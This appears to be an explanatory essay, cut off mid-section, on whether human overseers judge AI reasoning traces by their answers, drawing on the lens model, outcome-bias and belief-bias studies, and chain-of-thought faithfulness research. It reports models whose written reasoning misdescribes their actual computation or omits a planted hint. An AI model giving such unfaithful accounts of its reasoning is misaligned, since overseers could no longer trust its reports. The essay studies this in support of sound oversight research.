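# Do human overseers judge AI reasoning by its answers?

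## The lens model and the two kinds of evidence about AI reasoning

An overseer of an AI system is a person who judges its work to accept it, reject it, correct it or train the system further. When the system is a language model, the work usually consists of an answer and a reasoning trace, which is the series of written steps the model produces before or alongside the answer. Suppose an overseer asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose legs measure 5 cm and 12 cm. The trace applies the Pythagorean theorem and gets a hypotenuse of 16 cm, although the correct length is 13 cm. A few lines later, it adds 13 cm to the two legs without mentioning the earlier figure, and the model gives the correct answer, 30 cm. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a similar triangle in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* to illustrate a pattern that earlier researchers documented in language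 models, in which an error appears in the steps and disappears before the answer without being corrected in the text.

The overseer now has two conflicting pieces of evidence. The correct answer is an outcome cue, meaning evidence about the result. The miscalculated hypotenuse is a process cue, meaning evidence about how the model reached the result. People may rely on the outcome and neglect the process. If they do, they will approve models that are right for the wrong reasons, meaning models that reach correct outputs through reasoning or features that do not support them. Testing whether this happens requires measuring how strongly overseers' verdicts follow each kind of evidence and determining how strongly they should.

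### Criterion, cues and judge

Psychologists have a standard way of making both measurements, called the lens model. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, developed it in the middle of the twentieth century from an analogy by a colleague, Fritz Heider. *Brunswik's Lens Model*, by Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, describes a judge who wants to know something they cannot observe directly, called the criterion, such as tomorrow's weather. The judge can observe only cues, such as today's temperature, each of which is a fallible sign of the criterion. The cues stand between the judge and the criterion as a lens stands between the eye and an object.

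The model is symmetrical, with each cue correlated to some degree with both the criterion and the judge's verdicts. Brunswik called a cue's correlation with the criterion in the judge's environment its ecological validity, and the cue's correlation with the verdicts is its cue utilization. The correlation between the verdicts and the criterion is the judge's achievement. A good judge relies most on the cues with the highest validity.

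Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception research to clinical judgment in 1955. He had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test, and compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median psychologist's achievement was 0.47. Hammond could also correlate each inkblot feature with the test scores and with the estimates, which let him examine whether the psychologists relied on the features that predicted the scores.

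An overseer of AI reasoning is in a similar position. Even when the full derivation is on the page, the overseer sees only signs of whether it is sound, such as a step that looks familiar, a missing premise or two figures that disagree. The overseer infers from these whether the whole argument holds, and in a long or specialised derivation the inference often fails.

In the lens model, the ecological validity of a correct answer is a correlation coefficient, which can be high or low in a laboratory or anywhere else. Most psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely an experiment resembles real life. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems*, trace how the meaning changed. Brunswik had separately proposed representative design, the idea that experimenters should sample their situations from the environment they want to draw conclusions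 about, and later writers merged it with ecological validity. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, accepts both uses of the phrase as legitimate, but only Brunswik's applies in the lens model.

### The lens model equation

To put numbers on the two sides, researchers fit two linear regressions to the same cues. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, write them as follows, with $X_1$ to $X_k$ for the cues, $Y_e$ for the criterion in the environment and $Y_s$ for the judgment of the subject:

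$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \varepsilon_e$$

$$Y_s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{s,j} X_j + \varepsilon_s$$

The weights $\beta_{e,j}$ are those that best predict the criterion, and the weights $\beta_{s,j}$ are those that best reproduce the judge's verdicts. The two error terms hold whatever the cues leave unexplained. Achievement, $r_a$, then breaks down into parts:

$$r_a = G \, R_e \, R_s + C \sqrt{1-R_e^2} \, \sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

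$R_e$, the predictability of the environment, is how well the best linear combination of the cues predicts the criterion. It limits what even a skilled judge can achieve with these cues. $R_s$, the judge's consistency, is how well a fixed set of weights reproduces the judge's own verdicts. An overseer who scores the same solution differently on Monday and Friday has a low $R_s$. $G$, or matching, is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, and it is high when the judge's weights are proportional to the environment's. $C$ is the correlation between the two regressions' error terms. It is positive when the judge picks up something valid that the linear model lacks, such as a cue the researcher did not record or a rule that a weighted sum cannot express, like "one invalid step invalidates the whole proof".

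The worry about overseers is a claim about $G$. An invented example shows how much $G$ matters. The criterion is the soundness of the reasoning, and $C$ is zero. There is one outcome cue and one process cue, both standardized (mean zero, standard deviation one) and uncorrelated with each other. The best weights for predicting the criterion are 0.3 for the outcome cue and 0.8 for the process cue. Because the cues are uncorrelated, these weights are also their ecological validities, and predictability is $R_e = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.8^2} = 0.854$.

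Now take a judge with the weights the wrong way round, 0.8 on the outcome and 0.3 on the process. This judge's consistency is also 0.854. Matching is

$$G = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3}{0.854 \times 0.854} = 0.66$$

and achievement is $0.66 \times 0.854 \times 0.854 = 0.48$. A judge who is just as consistent but whose weights match the environment has a $G$ of 1 and an achievement of 0.73. Both judges see the same evidence, so the whole gap comes from the weights. Greater steadiness would not close it: if the first judge applied the reversed weights with perfect consistency, achievement would rise only to 0.56.

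Other judges with the same consistency fall in between or below:

| Weight on outcome | Weight on process | Matching (G) | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Judges lose little achievement by weighting the two cues imprecisely. A judge who counts both cues equally loses 0.07, and one who ignores the answer altogether loses even less. The large losses come when the weight on the process nears zero, so overseers can get the proportions somewhat wrong as long as they don't come close to ignoring the steps. Real judges in other fields do tolerably well on this measure, with a mean achievement of 0.55 across the 259 task environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected.

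The example's least realistic assumption is that the cues are uncorrelated, since sound reasoning tends to produce right answers. If the two cues correlate at 0.6 and the weights keep their proportions, the reversed judge's $G$ rises from 0.66 to 0.90, and at a correlation of 0.9 it reaches 0.98. An overseer who mostly checks answers would then look nearly as good as one who reads the steps. The difference would show mainly when the answer is right but the reasoning is unsound, or the reverse, and those cases are the reason to have an overseer read the reasoning.

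### Naming the criterion first

Every number above depends on using soundness as the criterion. If an overseer is judging something else, the same cues have different validities. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) gives an example from school arithmetic that separates three questions an overseer might ask. A student works out (−8) − (−5) by reasoning that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that, since there are negatives, the answer must be −3.

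The student's answer is right, and an overseer with an answer key needs nothing else to know that. For judging correctness, the outcome cue has a validity of 1, and any weight on the steps is wasted. But the correct answer is misleading evidence about whether the reasoning is sound and whether the student will stay right on new cases. The student applied an invalid rule, that subtraction with negatives gives a negative result. On (−5) − (−8), this rule gives −3, but the correct answer is 3.

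How misleading an answer is in general as evidence about reasoning depends on how often right answers come with flawed reasoning. Imran and Bulathwela used 20,964 responses from a mathematics teaching platform, which expert raters had sorted by answer and reasoning. About 60% were correct with sound reasoning, 38% were incorrect with an evident misconception, and 2% were correct with flawed reasoning. With those shares, the correlation between a right answer and sound reasoning is about 0.96. A teacher who graded the reasoning from the answer alone would have an excellent achievement score but would miss the flawed reasoning in all 343 responses in the last group.

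Two question types, the subtraction above and one on equivalent fractions, accounted for 71% of those students, because in both a common wrong method gives the right number. The validity of a cue therefore depends on the question. A right answer is strong evidence of understanding when mistakes on that question lead to wrong answers, but much weaker evidence when they don't.

Judging by outcomes is reasonable when the goal is to predict future performance. A long record of right answers on varied problems may predict the next answer better than a close reading of any single derivation, because a model that reasons soundly once can still make a mistake the next time. The record is weaker evidence when the new problems differ from the old ones, since a shortcut that worked before may fail. An overseer deciding whether to use one computed figure should therefore weigh the same reasoning trace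 differently from an overseer deciding whether to deploy a model in unfamiliar conditions.

Relying heavily on outcomes is therefore a mistake only relative to a stated criterion. If experimenters ask how good a solution is, and raters give high marks to one with a right answer and a bad derivation, the raters may have misjudged the derivation, or they may have taken the question to be about the answer. To distinguish these cases, experimenters have to specify in the instructions what raters should judge.

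Even "is the reasoning sound?" can mean either "is it free of errors?" or "does it support the conclusion?" *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 traces in which a model's final answer was right but the reasoning contained an error. In eight, the error was in an exploratory branch or the model corrected it before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were slips in numbers or algebra that didn't affect the conclusion. Only two traces lacked a valid argument for the answer. An overseer should therefore flag all 24 traces on the first reading but only two on the second. The triangle trace fails on either reading, because nothing in it supports the 13 that the final sum requires.

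### The written trace and the computation behind it

A further ambiguity is specific to AI systems. The trace is text, but the model's answer comes from numerical operations inside a neural network, which the text may or may not describe. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful when it correctly identifies the factors that caused the output and how they relate. Their definition has four requirements. The steps must be causally relevant, so that negating one would tend to change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the steps and not on a factor the text omits. The account must include the important causes, though it need not list every operation. The steps should also be sound, meaning correct by ordinary standards of reasoning. Barez and colleagues treat soundness as less strict than the rest, since a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning accurately.

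A model's stated reasoning can therefore be sound without being faithful, and the reverse. Lindsey and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues summarise, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The network combined features that performed calculation with others that worked like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is a valid method but omits the shortcut the network used.

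The triangle example is the opposite case. The written reasoning is flawed but the answer, 13, is right, so a process not described in the text must have produced it. The model may have calculated the answer correctly or remembered it, since 5, 12 and 13 are the sides of a textbook triangle. An overseer who calls the written reasoning flawed is right about the text but has learned little about the computation.

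*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when everything in the prompt that affects the answer does so through the trace. If some of that information affects the answer directly, the reasoning is unfaithful, even though the trace can still look plausible. Experimenters test for this by planting an answer in the prompt. In one such study that Barez and colleagues review, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and other researchers have cautioned that tests of this kind can overstate unfaithfulness.

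Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured step by step what a reader can learn about a model's computation from the text alone. They took traces from small language models working on mathematics problems, restarted the model from each point in the trace, usually 50 times, and counted how often it reached the same final answer. A step's importance is the change in that proportion after the step. In one geometry problem, the trace contains two almost identical remarks about a possible error. The first did not change the probability of the final answer, while the second, which exposed a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

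Du and colleagues then had other language models read the traces and pick out the steps that mattered. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements would allow. Special training brought them near that ceiling on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but it recovered only a small part of what could be found on traces that ended in a right answer. Human judges might read the traces differently, but the result suggests that process cues in the text have limited validity as evidence of how the model reached its answer, and are weakest when the answer is right.

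An overseer who neglects the steps therefore makes an error if the criterion is whether the written argument is sound, which careful reading can in principle establish. If the criterion is the mechanism inside the model, even an overseer who gives the steps great weight may go wrong, and intervening on the model will reveal more than rereading the steps. Researchers often confuse these two criteria. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces and estimated that 217 based a central method or safety claim on reading the trace as an account of the model's internal computation.

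### The lens model applied to trust in AI

The closest existing theory of how people make such judgments is the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) present in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* It combines Brunswik's lens model with a later theory of how people judge one another's personalities. The criterion is a system's actual trustworthiness, which nobody can observe directly, and the judgment is its perceived trustworthiness. Accuracy depends on four things: whether cues are relevant, meaning that they correlate with actual trustworthiness; whether they are available to the person judging; whether that person detects them; and whether the person utilizes them, meaning interprets and weights them properly.

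Relevance corresponds to ecological validity, but separating detection from utilization adds a distinction that the regression doesn't make. Suppose one overseer never notices that the hypotenuse changed from 16 to 13, and another notices but decides that it doesn't matter because the answer is right. If each behaves this way consistently, both will have a process weight near zero, so the weight alone can't distinguish them. The first overseer needs help finding errors, perhaps from software that marks inconsistent figures, while the second needs a reason to care about them.

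In Schlicker and colleagues' theory, the criterion for trustworthiness also depends on the task and on the individual standards of the person judging. In their example, a diagnostic system is 85% accurate. A novice whose standard is "better than I would do alone" may rightly find it trustworthy, while an expert with the same standard may want 95%. They also distinguish justified assessments from accurate ones. A person can weigh every available cue properly and still be wrong, because the cue that would have revealed the fault was missing. In the equation, a low $R_e$ lowers achievement however good the matching is.

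The theory also describes how one person's assessment of a system becomes a cue for the next person. Schlicker and colleagues call these secondary cues. Examples include a developer's published accuracy figure, a certifier's label and a colleague's recommendation. Each reflects the standards of whoever produced it. If an overseer approves a solution because the answer was right, the next person may take this as approval of the reasoning.

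The model is a conceptual proposal. Schlicker and colleagues used no data and write that each of its concepts still requires empirical evaluation. In a later study of AI medical agents, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues found that people ranged from no trust to complete trust, and listed participants' strategies for detecting and using cues among the reasons. Others have applied the lens model to related questions. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* to study what people prefer in AI responses, and *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies it to the weights that language models use when they act as judges. No lens-model study has yet measured the weights that human overseers give to outcome and process cues in AI reasoning, so the evidence on them has to come from experiments that varied one kind of cue while holding the other fixed, or that hid one of them.

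## Judging a decision by how it turned out

The simplest way to see how much weight people put on results is to keep the process the same and change only the result. Psychologists have done this with human decisions since the 1980s. They describe a choice made under uncertainty, write one version in which it ends well and another in which it ends badly, and ask people how good the choice was. When the ending changes people's ratings of the same choice, psychologists call it outcome bias.

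### One operation, two endings

The best-known demonstration is *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). In the first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated the decision in each. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), with 0 meaning that the decision and its opposite were equally good. Baron and Hershey reminded the students to rate the decision itself and "the quality of thinking that went into it".

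One case described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students gave this decision a mean rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Across the seven matched pairs of cases, the 20 students rated the version with the good outcome 0.70 higher on average. Of their 140 pairs of ratings, 44.3% favored the version with the good outcome, 9.3% favored the one with the bad outcome, and 46.4% were ties. Every student read both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so this design probably understates the effect.

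Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, yet those seven still rated decisions higher after good outcomes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but their ratings still differed by 0.29 to 1.43 points depending on the outcome. Asking overseers what they pay attention to is therefore a poor substitute for measuring it.

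Another experiment in the series used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, so the decision-maker could not have known something the text left out, as the students might have assumed the physician did. The scale now ran from −30 to 30. A man who turned down a sure $200 for an 80% chance of $300 got a mean rating of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of a gamble he declined also affected his rating. A man who took the sure $200 got a mean of 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

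The bias also affected predictions. In a further experiment, participants predicted how competent a physician would be in future, on a scale from 0 to 100. They knew that hospital staff, not the physician, carried out the procedures. The 25 who said outcomes should not affect this rating still rated competence 3.4 points higher after good outcomes. The difference is small, but an overseer makes the same kind of prediction when deciding whether to rely on a model again.

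### When an outcome is fair evidence

Judging a decision by its outcome is often reasonable, and Baron and Hershey set out the conditions. They divide information about a decision into three kinds: actor information, available only to the decision maker at the time of deciding; judge information, available only to the person who evaluates the decision later; and joint information, available to both.

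The outcome is information that the judge has and the decision maker did not. It is fair evidence about the decision when the decision maker knew things that the judge does not, because it can help the judge guess what those things were. Someone who knows only that a space shuttle exploded may reasonably suspect that its managers ignored warnings. Once the judge knows everything relevant that the decision maker knew, the outcome adds no further evidence about the decision. This is why the heart-surgery case states the death rate.

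An overseer who sees only a model's answer is like someone who knows only how a decision turned out. For this overseer, a right answer is fair evidence that the reasoning was sound. An overseer who sees the full reasoning has all the information needed to judge whether the written argument is sound. If they can also check every step, the answer gives them no further evidence about its soundness.

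Derivations do differ from operations in one way that matters here. A good decision to operate can end in death, but a valid derivation from true premises cannot end in a wrong answer. An overseer who learns that the answer is wrong therefore knows that the working contains a fault somewhere. A right answer gives no such guarantee, because errors can cancel out or play no part in the result. The danger for overseers thus lies mainly with right answers, when they credit the working with a success it did not produce. (Belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion seems true, is a close relative.)

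In practice overseers miss errors, and then a right answer is worth something even beside the full working. Suppose that 80% of a model's derivations are sound, and that a reader never faults a sound one but misses the error in 40% of the flawed ones. If the reader finds no error, the probability that the derivation is sound is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4} = 0.91$$

Now suppose that flawed derivations reach the right answer 10% of the time, whether or not the reader catches the flaw. If the reader also learns that the answer is right, the probability rises to

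$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.4 \times 0.1} = 0.99$$

If flawed derivations reached the right answer half the time, the figure would be only 0.95. A right answer can therefore reasonably give some reassurance to a reader who has found nothing wrong. It should not reassure a reader who has found a real error in a step that the conclusion needs because, in this example, a derivation with such an error is unsound whatever its answer.

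An overseer who is judging the computation inside the network never has all the information, however long the reasoning trace is. The answer is therefore still fair evidence about that computation, as it was in the triangle problem.

Psychologists have disagreed about how much of this behaviour is bias. Hershey and Baron criticised research on the subject for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias at all. Lipshitz (1995) replied in *Judgment by Outcomes* that researchers can study such judgments without settling that question. The lens model makes this easier because it measures how much people rely on a cue (cue utilization) separately from how well the cue predicts what they are judging (ecological validity).

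### How large the effect is

Twenty students are too few to estimate the size of an effect precisely. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery case online with 692 participants. Each participant read only one version and had to answer questions about it correctly, including one on the death rate, before giving a rating.

| Who decided | Mean rating after success | Mean rating after death | Standardized difference (d) |
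|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

A d of 1.10 means that the two groups' average ratings differed by slightly more than one standard deviation. For groups of equal size, the formula $r = d/\sqrt{d^2+4}$ converts these differences to correlations of about 0.48 and 0.36. These correlations are cue utilizations for a cue that carried no information about the quality of the decision. They would probably be lower if the decisions themselves varied across cases, because other cues would then account for some of the variation in the ratings.

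Aiyer and colleagues also looked separately at the participants who said that outcomes should not count. These participants showed the bias too (d = 0.64), but there were only 44 of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08.

The small size of that group is surprising. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, participants in the four conditions gave mean answers between 4.1 and 4.5, where 5 meant "definitely yes". In 1988, seven out of eight students said they should not. Some of the online participants may have thought the question was about the operation's possible outcomes, which a good decision maker should consider. Others may have believed that a good outcome makes a decision better, though only about 16% mentioned the outcome when they explained their ratings. If overseers similarly believe that a right answer makes the reasoning better, they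 are using a different criterion from the experimenter's, and telling them to be less biased would not resolve the disagreement.

No group in the experiment rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so the results don't show whether success raised ratings, death lowered them, or both. The distinction matters for oversight because overseers could make two different errors: approving bad reasoning because its answer is right, or rejecting good reasoning because its answer is wrong.

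Outcomes seem to sway people's judgments more when each person sees only one version of a case. According to *Moral luck in investment contexts*, Kneer and Machery found that most people who compared a lucky and an unlucky outcome side by side judged the two morally equivalent, while people who saw only one outcome were swayed by it. They attributed the effect mainly to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. That explanation fits the heart-surgery case less well, because the participants had just confirmed that the risk was 8%, though some may not have believed the figure. An overseer usually sees one trace with one answer, the condition in which the effect is strong.

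### Whether people also ignore the process

These comparisons keep the decision constant, so they measure how much weight people give to the outcome but not how much they give to the process. Measuring both requires varying the quality of the decision as well. Some of Baron and Hershey's other cases do this, and the results suggest that people don't judge by outcomes alone.

One set of cases concerned a woman with a 5% chance of having a cancer. She and her physician had agreed not to treat it immediately unless the probability reached 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers and give a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. After a positive result, the probability of cancer would be

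$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.2} = 0.17$$

This is still below the threshold, so no X-ray result could have justified treatment. Because the X-ray had a cost and a risk, the physician should have skipped it.

In one experiment, 41 students rated the physician's decision on the scale from −30 to 30:

| Decision | Woman proved healthy | Woman proved to have cancer |
|---|---|---|
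| X-ray ordered | 16.8 | 11.2 |
| X-ray skipped | −1.0 | −9.3 |

The outcome changed the ratings by about 7 points according to these means, although the text of the article gives 3.5. The physician's decision changed them far more, by about 19 points, and in the wrong direction. When Baron and Hershey used the same cases in a later experiment, the outcome changed the ratings by about 3 points and the decision by about 27.

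So the students paid plenty of attention to the process, but gave credit for a step that looked careful but was useless. In the lens model, this lowers matching (G) just as neglecting the process does, but the remedy is different. An overseer who likes to see a model "double-check" its work, without asking whether the check could have caught anything, needs help telling good steps from bad ones. Telling this overseer to look harder at the steps might only lead them to give more weight to a misleading cue.

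Another experiment compared how a decision's outcome and its quality affected people's judgments of it. The participants were 111 students in a decision-making class that Baron taught. Each imagined being paired with another student who would choose decks of cards for both of them, and each would win $20 if the card drawn was red. An ordinary deck was half red, and a "mystery" deck had an unknown mix. In one condition, the other student chose the mystery deck first and the ordinary deck second, and the pair either won both times or lost both times.

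A red card from the mystery deck suggests that the deck has many red cards, so the student was wrong to switch after a win but sensible to switch after a loss. The student who lost had therefore chosen better. But when the pair won, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose again and only 1 became less willing. When the pair lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Only a few mentioned in their written comments that the mystery deck offered something to learn from, so most may have missed the process cue rather than noticed and ignored it.

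A similar conflict appears in a much larger survey. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) put a version of the heart-surgery case to 2,058 Americans as part of a dataset for simulating individual people with language models. The mean rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. When the same people answered again about four weeks later, the means were 1.64 and 1.04. The survey materials list an 8% risk of death for the successful operation and 2% for the failed one, so the decision people rated lower was the safer one.

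The difference in risk should have pushed the ratings the other way, so the survey is stronger evidence of outcome bias than its mean ratings suggest. It is weaker evidence that people disregard risk, because each participant saw only one of the two figures, and it is hard to say whether 2% is a good risk or 8% a bad one without a comparison. An overseer who reads a single trace has the same difficulty judging whether an approximation or assumption is acceptable.

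### Expert reviewers

Specialists might do better than students and online volunteers, who have no professional stake in medical decisions. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 112 practising anesthesiologists. They took 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm, covering eight recognised classes of complication, and wrote a second version of each that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent, or a permanent one temporary. The anesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study, rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate, or impossible to judge.

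In 15 of the 21 pairs, the reviewers judged the care significantly more harshly when the injury was permanent. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points.

Some of this may have been legitimate by Baron and Hershey's standard. A case summary leaves things out, and a reviewer might infer from a permanent injury that the anesthesiologist reacted more slowly than the summary suggests. The experiment cannot separate that inference from a reaction to the harm itself. The gamble experiments rule out such an inference because they gave participants complete information, but those participants were students. None of the studies here tested experts who had complete information.

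Even so, a shift of about 30 points is large for people reviewing work in their own specialty. The reviewers had no checklist and relied on their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. An engineer who reviews an AI system's log after an accident may work similarly, knowing the outcome but having only a partial record and no fixed standard for judging the system's steps.

All the cases the anesthesiologists judged ended badly, and only the severity varied. The study therefore shows that experts judge more harshly as harm increases, but it does not test whether they would overlook poor care after a fully successful result. An overseer faces that untested situation when a bad derivation ends in a right answer.

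### Trust in automated aids

Most of the relevant experiments on machine decision makers measure trust. In *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave 35 university students 60 trials of a mental-rotation task. In each trial, the participant looked at a three-dimensional object and chose which of five pictures showed it from another angle. An AI system then tried to recognise the object in the chosen picture and displayed its guess. The participant could then confirm or withdraw the choice before seeing the correct answer and rating their trust in the system on a sliding scale.

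Kim and colleagues compared two errors the system could make after a participant chose the wrong picture. In a plain error, it displayed an object that was neither the one in the chosen picture nor the target. In a false reassurance, it displayed the target, which implied that the wrong choice was right. Trust fell by an average of 0.8 points after a plain error and 7.0 points after a false reassurance. Participants correctly withdrew their choice 62.7% of the time after a plain error and 24.2% after a false reassurance.

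Kim and colleagues read this as outcome bias. They argue that the system was wrong in both cases and that participants judged it more harshly when the result was worse. But the two errors also differ in kind. Although the system misrecognised the picture in a plain error, the object it displayed did not match the target, which correctly suggested that the choice was wrong. A false reassurance suggested that a wrong choice was right. Someone who wants an aid that catches mistakes therefore has good reason to lose more trust in it after a false reassurance, even before seeing any consequences.

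The plain errors were probably harder to notice as well. After a false reassurance, the feedback showed the target object under a choice now marked as wrong, which made the system's mistake obvious. To spot a plain error, participants had to work out that the displayed object was not the one in the picture they had chosen, which took another mental rotation on a trial where they had just got one wrong. They may have lost little trust because they forgave the faulty recognition, given that it did little harm, or because they never noticed it.

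The size of this result is also uncertain, though its direction seems safe. Kim and colleagues report a difference of 8.98 points in trust, but the means in their table differ by 6.2. The other significant differences they report match the table, apart from rounding. Their test also has 64 degrees of freedom for error, which would be right for 66 separate people, but the data came from 35 participants, 31 of whom experienced both errors.

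An earlier experiment from the same laboratory is a better test because the machine's error stays the same. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), 75 participants studied a series of pictures and then, in each of 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. After they gave a first answer, an automated aid recommended left or right. They then gave a final answer and learned whether it was correct. Because there were only two options, this feedback always revealed whether the aid had been right.

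When the participant's first answer was right and the aid's advice was wrong, trust in the aid fell by 3.7 points out of 100 if the participant kept their answer and ended up correct, and by 5.0 if they followed the aid and ended up wrong. The difference is modest (d = 0.36) but statistically significant. When the aid's advice was right, trust rose by 1.6 points after a wrong final answer and 1.9 after a correct one, which is not a significant difference.

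Yang and colleagues concluded that people partly forgive an aid's error when it does no damage. But participants chose whether to follow the advice, so trials with harmful errors may have differed from trials with harmless ones in other ways. People are more likely to give up an answer they were unsure of, and being misled after relying on an aid may hurt trust for reasons unrelated to the score. An experimenter could remove this problem by assigning the final result at random. The aids in both experiments also gave no reasons for their advice, so participants had no reasoning to weigh against the outcome.

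### Do people judge machines differently from humans?

People might hold machines to a different standard. In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) summarize their findings by saying that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If this is right, the human cases above would understate how heavily overseers of AI rely on results.

The book draws on experiments with 5,904 people in the United States, recruited through an online marketplace. Each participant read scenarios in which either a person or a machine performed an action. Between 150 and 200 people judged each version, on questions such as how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was.

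One scenario closely resembles the heart-surgery case. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm can either save half the town for certain or attempt a full evacuation that has a 50% chance of success. When the decision maker took the safe option, participants rated the politician and the algorithm about equally on harm and morality. When the full evacuation failed, they judged the algorithm's choice more harmful and less moral than the politician's identical choice. They also rated the politician higher when the evacuation succeeded, which suggests that they didn't judge the algorithm by the outcome alone.

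The general claim rests on a statistical model of more than 27,000 responses. It predicts the perceived wrongness of an action, $W$, from its perceived harm, $H$, and perceived intention, $I$, all on scales from 0 to 1. Leaving out the error term and the adjustments for individual respondents, the model is

$$W = B_1 H + B_2 I + B_3 HI$$

Hidalgo and colleagues fitted it separately for machines and humans:

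| Agent | Harm ($B_1$) | Intention ($B_2$) | Harm × intention ($B_3$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Human | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

The effect of harm on wrongness is $B_1 + B_3 I$, where $I$ is how intentional the action seems. For an action that seems wholly unintentional, the effect is 0.35 for machines and 0.18 for humans. For one that seems fully intentional, it is 0.65 for machines and 0.70 for humans. Accidental harm therefore affects people's judgment of a machine about twice as much as their judgment of a person, and the gap nearly disappears for deliberate harm. Intention matters more in judging humans. At the highest level of harm, moving from no intention to full intention adds 0.35 to the wrongness of a human's action and 0.14 to that of a machine's.

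But the book's summary overstates the contrast. Harm alone explains more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for both machines and humans, and intention alone explains at most 2% for either. People judge both largely by harm, and adjust more for intention when the agent is human. Hidalgo and colleagues call their formula a simplification. Using harm and intention as predictors, even though the agent's identity affects both, requires an assumption they describe as "heroic".

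The finding that people give less weight to a machine's intentions also does not show how much weight overseers would give to its reasoning steps, because intention and reasoning are different. A physician can mean well and calculate badly, and a reasoning trace may show that a model used an invalid step without suggesting that it meant any harm.

Later work has qualified the contrast between humans and machines. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) states that research on how people judge AI decisions has reached no consistent conclusion. One well-known experiment found that people blame a robot for failing to sacrifice one miner to save four, but blame a human for doing it. Hidalgo and colleagues repeated that experiment with 200 people and found only a slight difference in the same direction, which was not statistically significant.

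Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines?*, ran a randomized experiment that varied how human-like a machine appeared. Participants judged machines more as they judge humans when the machines seemed to have more agency (the ability to plan and act), but not when they seemed more able to feel. The algorithm in the tsunami scenario had no voice and offered no reasons. A language model that sets out a plan and argues for it may seem to have much more agency, so overseers may judge it more as they would judge a colleague.

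## Judging an argument by its conclusion

How good a decision was is partly a matter of opinion, but deductive arguments have a stricter standard. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. Whether the conclusion is in fact true does not settle the matter, because a bad argument can reach a true conclusion. Psychologists have nevertheless found since the 1920s that people tend to call an argument valid when they already believe its conclusion, a tendency known as belief bias. An overseer who grades a reasoning trace knowing that its answer is right is in a similar position to someone reading an argument for a thing they already believe. ("Valid" in this section has its logical meaning, not Brunswik's.)

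### Crossing validity with belief

*On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) reports the experiment that most later researchers copied. It used syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and varied their validity and believability independently. In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates each judged four arguments, one of each kind, and each argument was set in a short passage written like a news article. The instructions asked them to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

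This is one set of arguments, lightly reworded, with the share of students who accepted each kind:

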